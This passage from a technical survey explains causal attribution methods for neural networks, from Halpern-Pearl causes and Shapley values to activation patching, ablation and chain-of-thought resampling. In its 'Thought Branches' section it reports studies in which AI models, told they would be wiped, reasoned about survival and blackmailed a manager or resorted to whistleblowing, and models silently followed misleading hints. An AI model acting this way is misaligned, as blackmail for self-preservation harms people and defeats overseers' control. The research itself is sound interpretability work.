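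Liu and colleagues replace the backtracking conditional with an explicit rule, which is to move probability as little as possible. They acknowledge that this rule is also a modelling choice. It depends on the units, because measuring one noise term on a finer scale makes changes to it look larger.

A more useful check for attribution is to look for conclusions that hold under every closeness measure. Suppose all three components of the toy network are on and Y = 1. Three states, (0,0,0), (0,0,1) and (0,1,0), would have given Y = 0. If we count the components that change, the last two tie as the closest. But $h_1$ is off in all three, so under any measure $h_1$ would have been off if Y had been 0. Only the answers for $h_2$ and $h_3$ depend on the measure.

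Sometimes knowing the high-level intervention is enough to answer a counterfactual question about internal states. Suppose someone set S to 1 and saw Y = 1, and we ask what would have been different if Y had been 0 with S still at 1. The only state with S = 1 and Y = 0 is (0,1,0), so the realisation would have been (0,1) and $h_3$ would have been off. We don't need a closeness measure or realisation weights to conclude this, but we still don't know which of the three possible histories occurred.

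### Cause repertoires

*What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) starts from the output that actually occurred. Its framework adapts integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness, but doesn't depend on any claim about consciousness.

A cause repertoire is the distribution over earlier states given the present one, under uniform interventions. For a single output y and a complete setting x of the earlier components, it is

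$$\pi(x\mid y)=\frac{P(y\mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'}P(y\mid do(x'))}$$

To get the probability for one component or a group, we add up the settings that contain it. The cause ratio then compares this probability with π(x), its value when every setting is equally likely:

$$\rho=\log_2\frac{\pi(x\mid y)}{\pi(x)}$$

The result is in bits, and one bit means that the output doubles the probability.

In the toy network, we set the three components to each of their eight possible states equally often. Y is 1 in five of them: the four with $h_1$ = 1, plus (0,1,1). Component $h_1$ is on in four of the five, so its probability of being on rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Components $h_2$ and $h_3$ are each on in three of the five, so theirs rise to 0.6. The cause ratios are

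- $h_1$ = 1: $\log_2(0.8/0.5)$ = 0.678 bits
- $h_2$ = 1 or $h_3$ = 1: $\log_2(0.6/0.5)$ = 0.263 bits

Albantakis and colleagues analyse the same network with different input labels, as (A AND B) OR C, and also get 0.678 bits for C, the input that can turn on the output by itself.

The 0.8 isn't the probability that $h_1$ was on in a particular run. If $h_1$ were on in only 10 percent of ordinary runs, and $h_2$ and $h_3$ were each on in half of them, all independently of one another, the probability that $h_1$ was on given Y = 1 would be 31 percent. Albantakis and colleagues ignore these frequencies on purpose, because they think that how often a state occurs has no bearing on what it causes when it does.

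#### Groups of components

The pair $h_2$ = $h_3$ = 1 occurs in two of the eight states, both among the five with Y = 1. Conditioning on Y = 1 therefore raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.4, which again gives 0.678 bits. The two ratios match because each setting guarantees Y = 1 on its own. Any setting that does so gets $\log_2(8/5)$ bits, the maximum possible.

To find the actual cause, Albantakis and colleagues consider only the values that components actually took. They choose the group with the highest ratio, and when a group ties with a smaller group inside it, they drop the larger one. If the effect consists of several outputs, they count only the information that the outputs give together beyond what they give separately. In the state (1,0,1), the cause of Y = 1 is $h_1$. In (0,1,1), the cause is $h_2$ and $h_3$ jointly. When all three are on, $h_1$ ties with the pair $h_2$ and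 $h_3$, and the framework leaves the cause undetermined between them instead of counting both.

Ties become a serious problem in units with many inputs. A threshold unit, a simple model of a neuron, switches on when at least k of its equally important inputs are on. Albantakis and colleagues prove that the actual cause of such a unit being on is always a set of exactly k active inputs. If k is 40 and 50 inputs are on, more than 10 billion sets tie for the actual cause.

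The strength of a cause also depends on what the analyst treats as fixed. Suppose a unit has four inputs and a threshold of three, and only the last input is off. The three active inputs are the cause, with a strength of 1.68 bits. If the analyst treats the last input as fixed at off, the cause is the same but its strength is 3 bits.

#### A small classifier

Albantakis and colleagues apply the framework to an image classifier with three pixels and three detectors. One detector responds to a single dot, one to a segment of two adjacent pixels, and one to a full line. In their example, only the third pixel is on, so the dot detector is on and the other two are off.

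Under the paper's definitions, the dot detector is on because of the whole pattern, while the segment detector is off because the middle pixel is off. The middle pixel is also the cause of these two facts taken together. The whole pattern would guarantee both, but once we know that the dot detector is on, learning that the segment detector is off adds no information about the pattern.

This shows that the method can give different causes for different parts of an output, though a hand-built classifier with eight possible inputs is not much of a test. The framework requires discrete states and knowledge of how the system responds to every one of them, including states that never arise in practice. Twenty on-off components already have more than a million states, and the activations in a language model are continuous. The method also works on one step at a time. Albantakis and colleagues suggest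 that it could skip over several steps, but it would then ignore what happened in between.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The best-known formal definition of an actual cause comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, and has several versions. In Halpern's version of 2015, a set of variables having certain values is a cause of an outcome under three conditions:

1. The values and the outcome both occurred.
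2. The outcome would not have occurred if those variables had taken some other values while a suitable set of other variables, possibly empty, stayed at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

Like a backtracking counterfactual, Halpern and Pearl's definition depends on what would have happened otherwise, but it changes variables by intervention. Unlike the cause ratio, it gives a yes-or-no answer and doesn't average over other states. The difference is clearest for an "exclusive or" unit, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. In any given run, flipping either input changes the output, so each input is a cause under their definition. Albantakis and colleagues average over the other input, which makes each input's ratio zero, so they count only the pair as the cause.

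The toy network is a well-known test case. In the usual story, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In the state (1,0,1), C loads and shoots ($h_1 = 1$), B doesn't shoot ($h_2 = 0$), A loads B's gun ($h_3 = 1$), and the prisoner dies. Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 definition counted A's loading as a cause, and they revised it in 2005 to avoid this result. In the framework of Albantakis and colleagues, A's loading has an effect of 0.263 bits on the death because they average over whether B shoots, but C is the only actual cause.

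The definitions also group components differently:

| State | Albantakis and colleagues | Halpern's 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0), (1,0,1) or (1,1,0) | $h_1$ | $h_1$ |
| (0,1,1) | $h_2$ and $h_3$ together | $h_2$, and separately $h_3$ |
| (1,1,1) | Undetermined: $h_1$, or $h_2$ and $h_3$ together | $h_1$ with $h_2$, and separately $h_1$ with $h_3$ |

For this network, the middle column lists the smallest groups that guarantee the output, which are the kind needed to reproduce a behaviour. The last column lists the smallest groups whose removal prevents the output, which are the kind needed to block a behaviour.

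### Responsibility and blame

A yes-or-no definition of cause treats a voter in an 11–0 election much like one in a 6–5 election. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern introduced degrees of responsibility in 2004 to distinguish them. The responsibility of a cause is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. A voter on the winning side has responsibility 1 after a 6–5 vote but 1/6 after an 11–0 vote, because five others would have to switch before the outcome depended on that voter. In the toy network, $h_1$ has responsibility 1 in the state (1,0,0), but when all three components are on, each has responsibility 1/2.

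Responsibility applies to a fully known situation. Blame is the average responsibility over the situations an observer considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner without knowing which of their rifles has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

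Chockler and Halpern use what an agent believed before acting, since they are interested in moral blame. To attribute an output that has already occurred, we can take the same average after updating on the output. Suppose that all eight states of the toy network are equally likely and we then see Y = 1:

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it was on | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
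| Probability that Y would have been 0 without it | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Blame | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last two rows differ only because of the state (1,1,1), where no single component was necessary but each has responsibility 1/2.

If we also know that someone set S to 1, that state is impossible, so blame equals the probability of necessity and depends on the realisation weights in the same way. Blame is the closest measure in this section to a top-down estimate, because it averages judgements about each possible history, weighted by the observer's probabilities.

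## What patching, ablation and resampling average over

Like blame, the results of most interpretability experiments are averages, but they are taken over whatever the experimenters chose to run, whether pairs of prompts, random sets of components, or fresh continuations of a text. Those choices determine the realisation weights, which the experimenters usually don't state.

To see the effect in the toy network, we need to know how often each combination of values ordinarily occurs. The pair $(h_1, h_2)$ is already (1,0) in 10 percent of runs and (0,1) in 40 percent. Suppose it is (0,0) in another 40 percent and (1,1) in the remaining 10 percent, and $h_3$ is on half the time whatever the values of $h_1$ and $h_2$. Y is then 1 in 40 percent of runs.

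### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention, or activation patch, gives a component the activation it has on a different input while the rest of the model runs on the original input. The original input is called the base and the other one the source. A test of a high-level hypothesis goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the source and save the component's activation.
2. Run the network on the base, overwrite the component with the saved activation, and recompute everything downstream.
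3. Do the same in the high-level model, giving the matching variable the value it has on the source.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A network computes the AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1, using two hidden units:

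$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2$$

The model answers "true" when $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four input pairs. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ carries the first input and $h_2$ the second.

When the base is (0,1) and the source is (1,1), the patch sets $h_1$ to 0.60, its value on the source. $h_2$ keeps its base value of 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false". The high-level model takes a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base, so it predicts "true". The hypothesis fails this test, although the network is correct on every ordinary input.

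Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs on which the network and the high-level model agree. Write f for the network, g for the high-level model, H for the component, X for its matching variable and D for the set of inputs:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|^2}\sum_{b,s\in D}\mathbb{1}\Big[\tau\big(f(b;\,H\leftarrow H(s))\big)=g\big(\tau(b);\,X\leftarrow X(\tau(s))\big)\Big]$$

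The AND network has 16 pairs, and the hypothesis fails only on the one above, so its accuracy is 94 percent. This is less impressive than it looks, because the high-level model predicts that the patch won't change the answer on 12 of the 16 pairs, and the rival hypothesis that $h_1$ does nothing would be right on 13. On the four pairs where the patch should change the answer, the original hypothesis is right on three.

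Patching also determines the realisation weights. In the toy network, it carries out do(S=1) with whichever pair the source has. If the sources are ordinary runs, the weights on (1,0) and (0,1) are 0.2 and 0.8, as in a natural intervention. The rule "Y = 1 whenever S is at least 1" is then right for 60 percent of sources with S = 1 and for all sources with other values of S, so its accuracy is 80 percent. If the experimenters balanced the sources so that (1,0) and (0,1) were equally common, the accuracy would be 87.5 percent for the same network and rule.

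With the ordinary weights, the same rule had an expected error of 0.4 on the measure that Beckers and colleagues use, which counts only the worst high-level intervention. Interchange accuracy averages that error with the errors on easy cases, which lowers it to 0.2.

### Learning which direction to patch

The patch on the AND network failed because each hidden unit mixes the two inputs. The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the two hidden values back gives two coordinates, each equal to one input. Patching the first coordinate gives the right answer on all 16 pairs.

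Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search, which the same 2023 paper introduced, learns it. Let R be a rotation of a layer's activations and P a projection that keeps a chosen number of the rotated dimensions. The patched activation is

$$h^*=R^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,R\,h(b)+P\,R\,h(s)\big]$$

so the chosen dimensions come from the source and the others from the base. The search adjusts R by gradient descent until the patched network's outputs match the high-level model's predictions as closely as possible. The network itself doesn't change. The base–source pairs therefore do two jobs: they determine which direction gets patched, and they provide the average that measures success.

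This edit keeps part of the base's activation, so it isn't an ordinary do() intervention. Geiger and colleagues define a broader class of operations to cover it, called "interventionals", in their 2025 paper on causal abstraction. An interventional turns a variable's existing function into a new one, which lets an experimenter change one concept in a layer and keep another that is spread over the same neurons.

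The 2023 experiments used small networks by current standards. One network received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the objects were equal in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesis was that it computed the two equalities separately. Alignment search reached 100 percent accuracy in the first layer, while a brute-force search for the best match between variables and groups of whole neurons reached 60 percent. The alternative hypothesis, that the layer stored the identity of the first object, never got above 55 percent, with chance at about 50. These figures are the best of three training runs, measured on the training data.

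The other experiment used BERT, a language model from 2018, which had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word. For example, being in a taxi implies being in a car, but with a "not" in both sentences, not being in a car implies not being in a taxi. Geiger and colleagues found a perfect match in layer 9 for two variables: whether the sentences contain a negation, and whether one word implies the other. They then searched inside the representation of the second variable and found that it split almost perfectly (97 to 98 percent) into the identities of the two words.

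So the intervention "make one word imply the other" can be carried out in many ways, one for each suitable pair of words, and a patch uses the pair in the source. This didn't matter for the task, because every suitable pair led to the same label, but it would matter for an output that depended on the specific words. The same kind of search found no such finer structure in the equality network.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

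Patching asks whether a component carries particular information. Ablation asks what happens without the component's usual contribution, and the answer depends on the replacement:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to 0.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average over a dataset.
- **Resample ablation** sets it to the value it has on a randomly chosen other input.

In each case, the usual result is the average change in the loss L, a number that measures how bad the output is:

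$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[L\big(f(x;\,H\leftarrow\tilde h)\big)-L\big(f(x)\big)\big]$$

Zero and mean ablation use the same replacement $\tilde h$ for every prompt, so they average only over the prompts x. Resampling takes $\tilde h$ from another prompt x′, so it also averages over x′.

In the toy network, zeroing $h_1$ changes Y in 15 percent of runs: all those with (1,0) and half of those with (1,1). Resampling $h_1$ changes Y in 24 percent of runs, because it sometimes switches $h_1$ on where it had been off. The percentages differ because zeroing tests whether Y depends on $h_1$ being on, while resampling tests whether Y depends on $h_1$ having a value that fits the prompt.

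Mean ablation would set $h_1$ to 0.2, a value it never takes and for which an OR gate has no rule. A real network would still produce an output, but it wasn't trained to handle such values, so its loss could go up or down for reasons unrelated to the component's normal role. Zero can be just as unusual. Resampling uses values that occur in normal runs, but it may combine them in new ways.

### Causal scrubbing

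Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, applies resampling to an entire hypothesis rather than one component. The hypothesis is a small causal graph whose nodes correspond to parts of the network. The test replaces every activation that the hypothesis says could have been different without affecting the result:

1. Choose a prompt and start from the network's output.
2. Work backwards. For each part that the hypothesis mentions, pick a random prompt that gives the corresponding variable the same value, and compute the part's activation from there.
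3. For each unmapped component, use an activation from any prompt at all.
4. Run the network with these replacements on many prompts and compare the average loss with the original loss.

The usual score is the share of the loss that the scrubbed network recovers:

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

The baseline $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after matching each output with the correct answer to some other prompt. The score can exceed 100 percent or fall below zero, so it isn't really a fraction.

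Suppose the toy network's own output Y counts as the correct answer, and the hypothesis is that only S matters. Scrubbing replaces $(h_1, h_2)$ with a pair from another run that has the same sum, and takes $h_3$ from a third run. The output is then wrong in 24 percent of runs. Shuffling the answers gives an error rate of 48 percent, so the hypothesis recovers half of the loss.

But if we had measured only how often Y is 1, the hypothesis would have passed perfectly, because the errors in the two directions cancel out and the rate is 40 percent both before and after scrubbing. The same can happen with neurons that represent two concepts at once and so cause occasional mistakes. If a hypothesis treats those mistakes as noise, scrubbing moves them to the wrong prompts but leaves the average loss about the same. Such a hypothesis is acceptable for explaining the model's overall performance, but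 it can't explain why the model made a mistake on a given prompt.

The realisation weights in causal scrubbing combine two of the options discussed earlier. Causal scrubbing keeps the ordinary joint frequencies of the inputs to each node of the hypothesis and, subject to that, samples prompts as randomly as possible, which is the maximum-entropy rule. The analyst can still take the unmapped components all from one random prompt, which preserves the correlations between them, or from different prompts, which doesn't. These two versions test slightly different hypotheses.

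### Ablating random sets of components

Removing one component at a time gives every component a score of zero when the output is overdetermined, as in the toy network with all three components on. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, switch off many components together. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works on one input z at a time:

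1. Choose a random subset C of the components, containing a fixed share of the total, and set their parameters to zero.
2. Run the network on z and record an output score. For a classifier, this is the margin by which the correct class beats the best wrong one.
3. Repeat this thousands of times with new subsets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the components left on:

$$f(z;C)\approx b+\sum_{i\notin C}w_i$$

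The coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution for component i. Suppose we start with all three components of the toy network on and switch off each with probability one half. The fitted coefficients are 0.75 for $h_1$ and 0.25 each for $h_2$ and $h_3$, with b = 0. These are more informative than three zeros, but they are averages over cases where other components are missing. With all three components on, the linear model predicts 1.25, while the actual output is 1.

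Shah and colleagues tested the method on three image classifiers. They correlated its predictions with the results of new random ablations, and did the same for predictions from removing one component at a time:

| Network and dataset | Components | Ablations per image | Correlation, COAR | Correlation, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
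| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The coefficients depend on the share of components the experimenters switch off. For ResNet-50, they fitted the coefficients with 5 percent of components off, and the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48 when they tested them with 10 percent off. Shah and colleagues also report useful predictions for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2, but these results too are from 2024, and both models are small.

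They then used the attributions to choose which filters to switch off. Switching off just three in ResNet-50 changed its answer for one image from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen", with no change in the average margin on other images. This is good evidence about a single output because it comes from rerunning the network on that image without those filters, rather than from the attributions themselves.

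### From an average to a single output

Apart from COAR, all these methods average over prompts, for an understandable reason. Researchers mostly want to know which algorithm a network implements, and a hypothesis about an algorithm should hold for every input. One successful patch might be a fluke. But the average can be far from the truth about any one run, as the toy network shows when we ask whether zeroing $h_1$ would change Y:

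| What we know about the run | Probability that zeroing $h_1$ changes Y |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 |
| Y = 1 | 0.375 |
| Someone set S to 1 (weights 0.2 and 0.8), and Y = 1 | 0.33 |
| The state was (1,0,0) | 1 |
| The state was (0,1,1) | 0 |

A typical ablation study reports the first row. An analyst can get the last two with the same techniques by holding different things fixed. The base has to be the actual prompt, with the same random draws if the model samples. The analyst also has to specify what would have replaced the component, since zero, a mean and a patch from a particular source can give different answers. If the realisation is unknown, the analyst uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the possible realisations given the observed output, as in the third row. If the output may be overdetermined, the analyst has to try combinations of components as well.

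The Dallas experiment comes close to this. It covers one answer to one prompt, so it doesn't show how often the Texas features matter for questions about capitals.

### Resampling a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a long text of intermediate steps, before they answer. Each sentence is an input to everything the model writes after it, so it is an intermediate state that people can read and replace.

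An older way to test how a sentence affects the model's answer is to interrupt the model just before and just after the sentence and make it answer each time. This misses effects that come later. If a sentence starts a plan that leads to the right answer only 50 sentences later, the model may still answer wrongly when interrupted right after that sentence.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish instead. To test sentence $S_i$, they keep everything before it and generate 100 continuations with $S_i$ in place and 100 in which the model writes a new sentence $T_i$ at that point. They discard the cases where $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$, as judged by a separate model that measures similarity of meaning. Then they compare the final answers in the two groups:

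$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

A is the answer with the original sentence, and A′ is the answer without it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are the same and grows as they become more different.

"Remove this idea" is a high-level intervention, and each new sentence is a realisation of it. Each realisation is weighted by how often the model produces it at that point in the text, excluding near-repeats. This is the earlier option of weighting by frequency given the upstream variables. Here we don't have to choose how coarsely to describe the upstream conditions, because sampling produces different sentences even when the preceding text is completely fixed.

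They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, using ten hard maths problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain, averaging 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, such as those that go back on an earlier step, influenced the answer most. When the model was interrupted, calculations ranked highest instead, probably because they change the answer the model would give at that point, even though an earlier plan has often made them inevitable.

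As a check, Bogdan and colleagues also ablated one sentence at a time by blocking all later attention to it, and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is to be expected because blocking attention is meant to isolate a sentence's direct effect on another, while resampling includes effects that pass through the sentences between them.

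Which kinds of step matter also depends on the prompt. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) applied the same type of analysis to problems whose premises contradict ordinary facts. Recalling facts and managing uncertainty were the most influential steps, but planning and calculation became the most influential when the prompt first told the model to acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual. Averaging over both kinds of prompt would hide this difference.

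Resampling is closer to a single case than the patching scores are, because it fixes the prompt and the earlier sentences. But it makes new random draws, so it doesn't use the answer the model actually gave. Suppose the model answers 12 in 90 percent of continuations with a particular sentence and in 30 percent without it. The importance score is about 1.03 (using natural logarithms), which doesn't show whether the sentence made 12 more or less likely. For a run that ended in 12, the Tian-Pearl bounds put the probability that the sentence was necessary between 0.67 and 0.78. A single number would require an assumption about how the draws in the two continuations correspond.

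### When a removed idea comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't guarantee that its content stays out of the chain, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how persistent an idea is by resampling again each time it returns. Its resilience is the number of rounds it survives. They also compute a stricter importance score, which requires the idea to be absent from the whole continuation:

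$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\text{ for all }j\ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

In the main test, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that a manager is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The test used 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models, with 100 continuations generated per sentence. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and their importance was close to zero (0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered much more. The simpler score had shown little difference between the types of sentence.

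The low score for survival statements suggests that the models would have blackmailed the manager about as often without making them, although Macar and colleagues note that self-preservation could still influence the models internally without appearing in the text. The high score for plans is harder to interpret. A chain that leads to blackmail almost has to mention the plan somewhere, so keeping only continuations that never mention it will remove most of the blackmail, whatever the original sentence contributed. The stricter score therefore measures the effect of an idea wherever it occurs in the chain, rather than the effect of one sentence.

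### Sampled steps and handwritten steps

Earlier studies of reasoning often inserted handwritten sentences. Macar and colleagues compared these with sentences that the model itself might have written. To insert an expression of doubt or an ethical consideration, for example, they had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. The other insertions were handwritten, taken from a different model, or taken from the same model in a different context.

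Sampled sentences changed how often the models resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing much more than the other insertions did, and for some types of sentence they eliminated the behaviour entirely. The effects of the other insertions were mostly near zero. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions in the chain. The difference in what the model wrote immediately afterwards was smaller:

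| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Sampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored sampled sentences about half as often as handwritten ones, but it changed its plan only slightly more often. In most of the remaining cases it acknowledged the sentence and carried on as before.

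In an ordinary transformer, the prompt and the text so far fix every activation, so a handwritten sentence would have exactly the same effect as a sampled one with the same words in the same place. The larger effect of sampled sentences must therefore come from which sentences each method selects. "Insert a doubt" is another ambiguous intervention. A generic doubt like "Actually, I'm not sure about this" may not relate to anything in the preceding text, while a sampled one tends to fit what came just before it. The sampled sentence may also introduce more than doubt, such as an alternative plan, which could account for part of its larger effect.

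The right set of sentences depends on the question, as it did for activations. We can use sampled sentences to learn the effect of doubt that arises naturally in the model's reasoning, while handwritten ones are more relevant for someone who plans to control a model by inserting stock phrases.

### Moving reasoning between prompts

*Thought Branches* also contains a version of patching that moves text. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer ("A professor thinks the answer is (B)"). They selected 40 questions where the hint raised the frequency of that answer by more than 10 percentage points, and for each they picked a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first i sentences of the chain to a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and counted how often it gave the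 hinted answer.

This separates the hint's influence through the reasoning from its direct influence on the answer. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. They conclude that the hint slightly biases many small decisions instead of producing one false step.

Unlike most of the methods above, this one uses the observed output, since it starts from chains that ended in the hinted answer. That makes the rising curve weaker evidence than it seems, because longer portions of any chain chosen for ending in B will tend to make B more likely, with or without a hint. A stronger sign of the hint's influence is that the model wrote "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, 30 percent less often when it had seen the hint.

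The same researchers used the opposite design to study general tendencies. A model read résumés and decided whether to interview the candidate. They generated 500 chains for each résumé and each version of the candidate's name, but resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the probability of a "yes" across each group. Descriptions of the candidate as overqualified pushed the model strongly towards "no". The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99 percent of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

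### Reasoning steps without words

Some newer models do part of their reasoning in hidden states that they never turn into text. Researchers can't write alternative steps for these models in ordinary language, so they have to go back to ablation. Li, Bai and colleagues studied two such designs in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Coconut feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, and CODI learns to imitate the hidden states of a model that reasons in words. Both took six hidden steps per question, on networks with up to about 4 billion parameters.

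The researchers set one step to zero, recomputed everything after it, and recorded how often the final answer changed:

$$\mathrm{Flip}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\tilde y_i^{(t)}\neq y_i\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the model's original answer to question i, right or wrong, and $\tilde y_i^{(t)}$ is its answer with step t set to zero. On school maths problems, zeroing a step changed 10 to 20 percent of answers or more in several models. On common-sense questions, the figure was mostly below 10 percent. The steps that mattered more were often in the middle. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and larger networks were less sensitive than small ones.

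If the model runs without random sampling, each term in the sum is the probability of necessity for one question, relative to a step of zeros. The flip rate is the average of these terms. To explain a particular answer, a researcher can look at its individual term, if a step of zeros is a sensible alternative. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model may never reach such a state. They also tried five other replacements, using averages and random noise, on one CODI model. The same steps stood out, though weaker replacements changed fewer answers. None of the five used the hidden state from a different question, so the comparison doesn't cover resample ablation.

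They also altered step t, stopped the reasoning at a later step s, and measured how much the model's predictions for the correct answer had shifted. In models that reason in words, at least 60 percent of a step's influence went to the next step. In the hidden-state models, much more of it skipped the next step, and in Coconut it often went from an early step straight to the last one. An investigator who traced an answer back one hidden step at a time could therefore miss its source. But these measurements use the correct answer even for questions that the model got wrong, so they don't explain its errors.

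The following table compares what each method holds fixed and what it averages over:

| Method | Held fixed | Averaged over | Uses the observed output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange accuracy | The component | Base–source pairs | No |
| Distributed alignment search | The network | Base–source pairs, which also determine the direction to patch | No |
| Zero or mean ablation | The replacement value | Prompts | Not in the average loss |
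| Resample ablation | The component | Prompts and replacement prompts | Not in the average loss |
| Causal scrubbing | The values of the hypothesis's variables | Prompts that share those values, and any prompts for unmapped components | No |
| COAR | One input | Random subsets of components | No |
| Resampling a sentence | The prompt and the earlier sentences | New sentences and continuations | Only to choose the chain |
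| Moving reasoning between prompts | The question and the moved sentences | Continuations | Only to choose the chain |
| Zeroing a hidden step | The step and its replacement | Questions | Yes, for each question before averaging |

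## Redundant components and internal states the model never reaches

An attribution can still be wrong even when we know exactly which low-level changes occurred. With all three components of the toy network on, removing $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone leaves Y at 1. Single ablations therefore suggest neither matters, even though removing both gives Y = 0.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

A common way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share out the winnings of a game among its players. Start with every component off, switch them on one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in the output when it comes on. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If N is the set of n components and v(C) is the output when only the components in C are on, then

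$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

With $h_3$ held at 1, only $h_1$ and $h_2$ are players. Whichever is switched on first raises Y from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each is first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2.

This splits the effect into shares that always add up to the total change in the output, with equal shares for interchangeable components. If $h_3$ is also a player, the values are 2/3 for $h_1$ and 1/6 each for $h_2$ and $h_3$, which again add up to 1. The COAR coefficients for the same state added up to 1.25.

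Shapley values don't show how the components work together. If the network computed $h_1$ AND $h_2$ instead, the component turned on second would get all the credit, and each would again average 1/2. But removing one component stops the output in the AND network and has no effect in the OR network, so someone who wants to block the output needs to know which network they have. The values also depend on what "off" means for an activation and on which components count as players. For example, adding $h_3$ lowers the value of $h_2$ from 1/2 to 1/6.

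### Causes that single ablations miss

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that most causal methods in interpretability share this weakness. They rely on a counterfactual theory of causation, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without that cause. In a well-known counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the breakage doesn't depend on either throw.

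Overdetermination of this kind is rare in everyday life but probably common in neural networks, where many neurons in a layer act at once and some have similar effects. Mueller's evidence is that people can prune a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance.

The same thing can happen when effects are a matter of degree. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third neuron that promotes country names. If the third neuron is already near its maximum activation, removing either detector alone barely changes that activation. Researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, so they would drop both detectors. Mueller argues that missing even a few causes can be harmful, because networks may represent some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and ablation studies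 would then systematically overlook those kinds.

A backup cause that acts only when the main one fails creates a further problem, which philosophers call preemption. Suppose $h_3$ is 1 and an extra rule in the toy network switches $h_2$ on whenever $h_1$ is off. On a run with $h_1$ on, $h_2$ is off, and $h_1$ alone produces Y = 1. Removing $h_1$ switches $h_2$ on, so Y stays at 1. The probability of necessity for $h_1$ is therefore 0, even though $h_1$ caused the output. To reveal its contribution, we have to remove $h_1$ while holding $h_2$ at its actual value of 0, a kind of test that Halpern's definition of an actual cause allows. Mueller expects simple ablation to find the main cause and miss only the backup, but this is true only if the backup doesn't fully restore the output.

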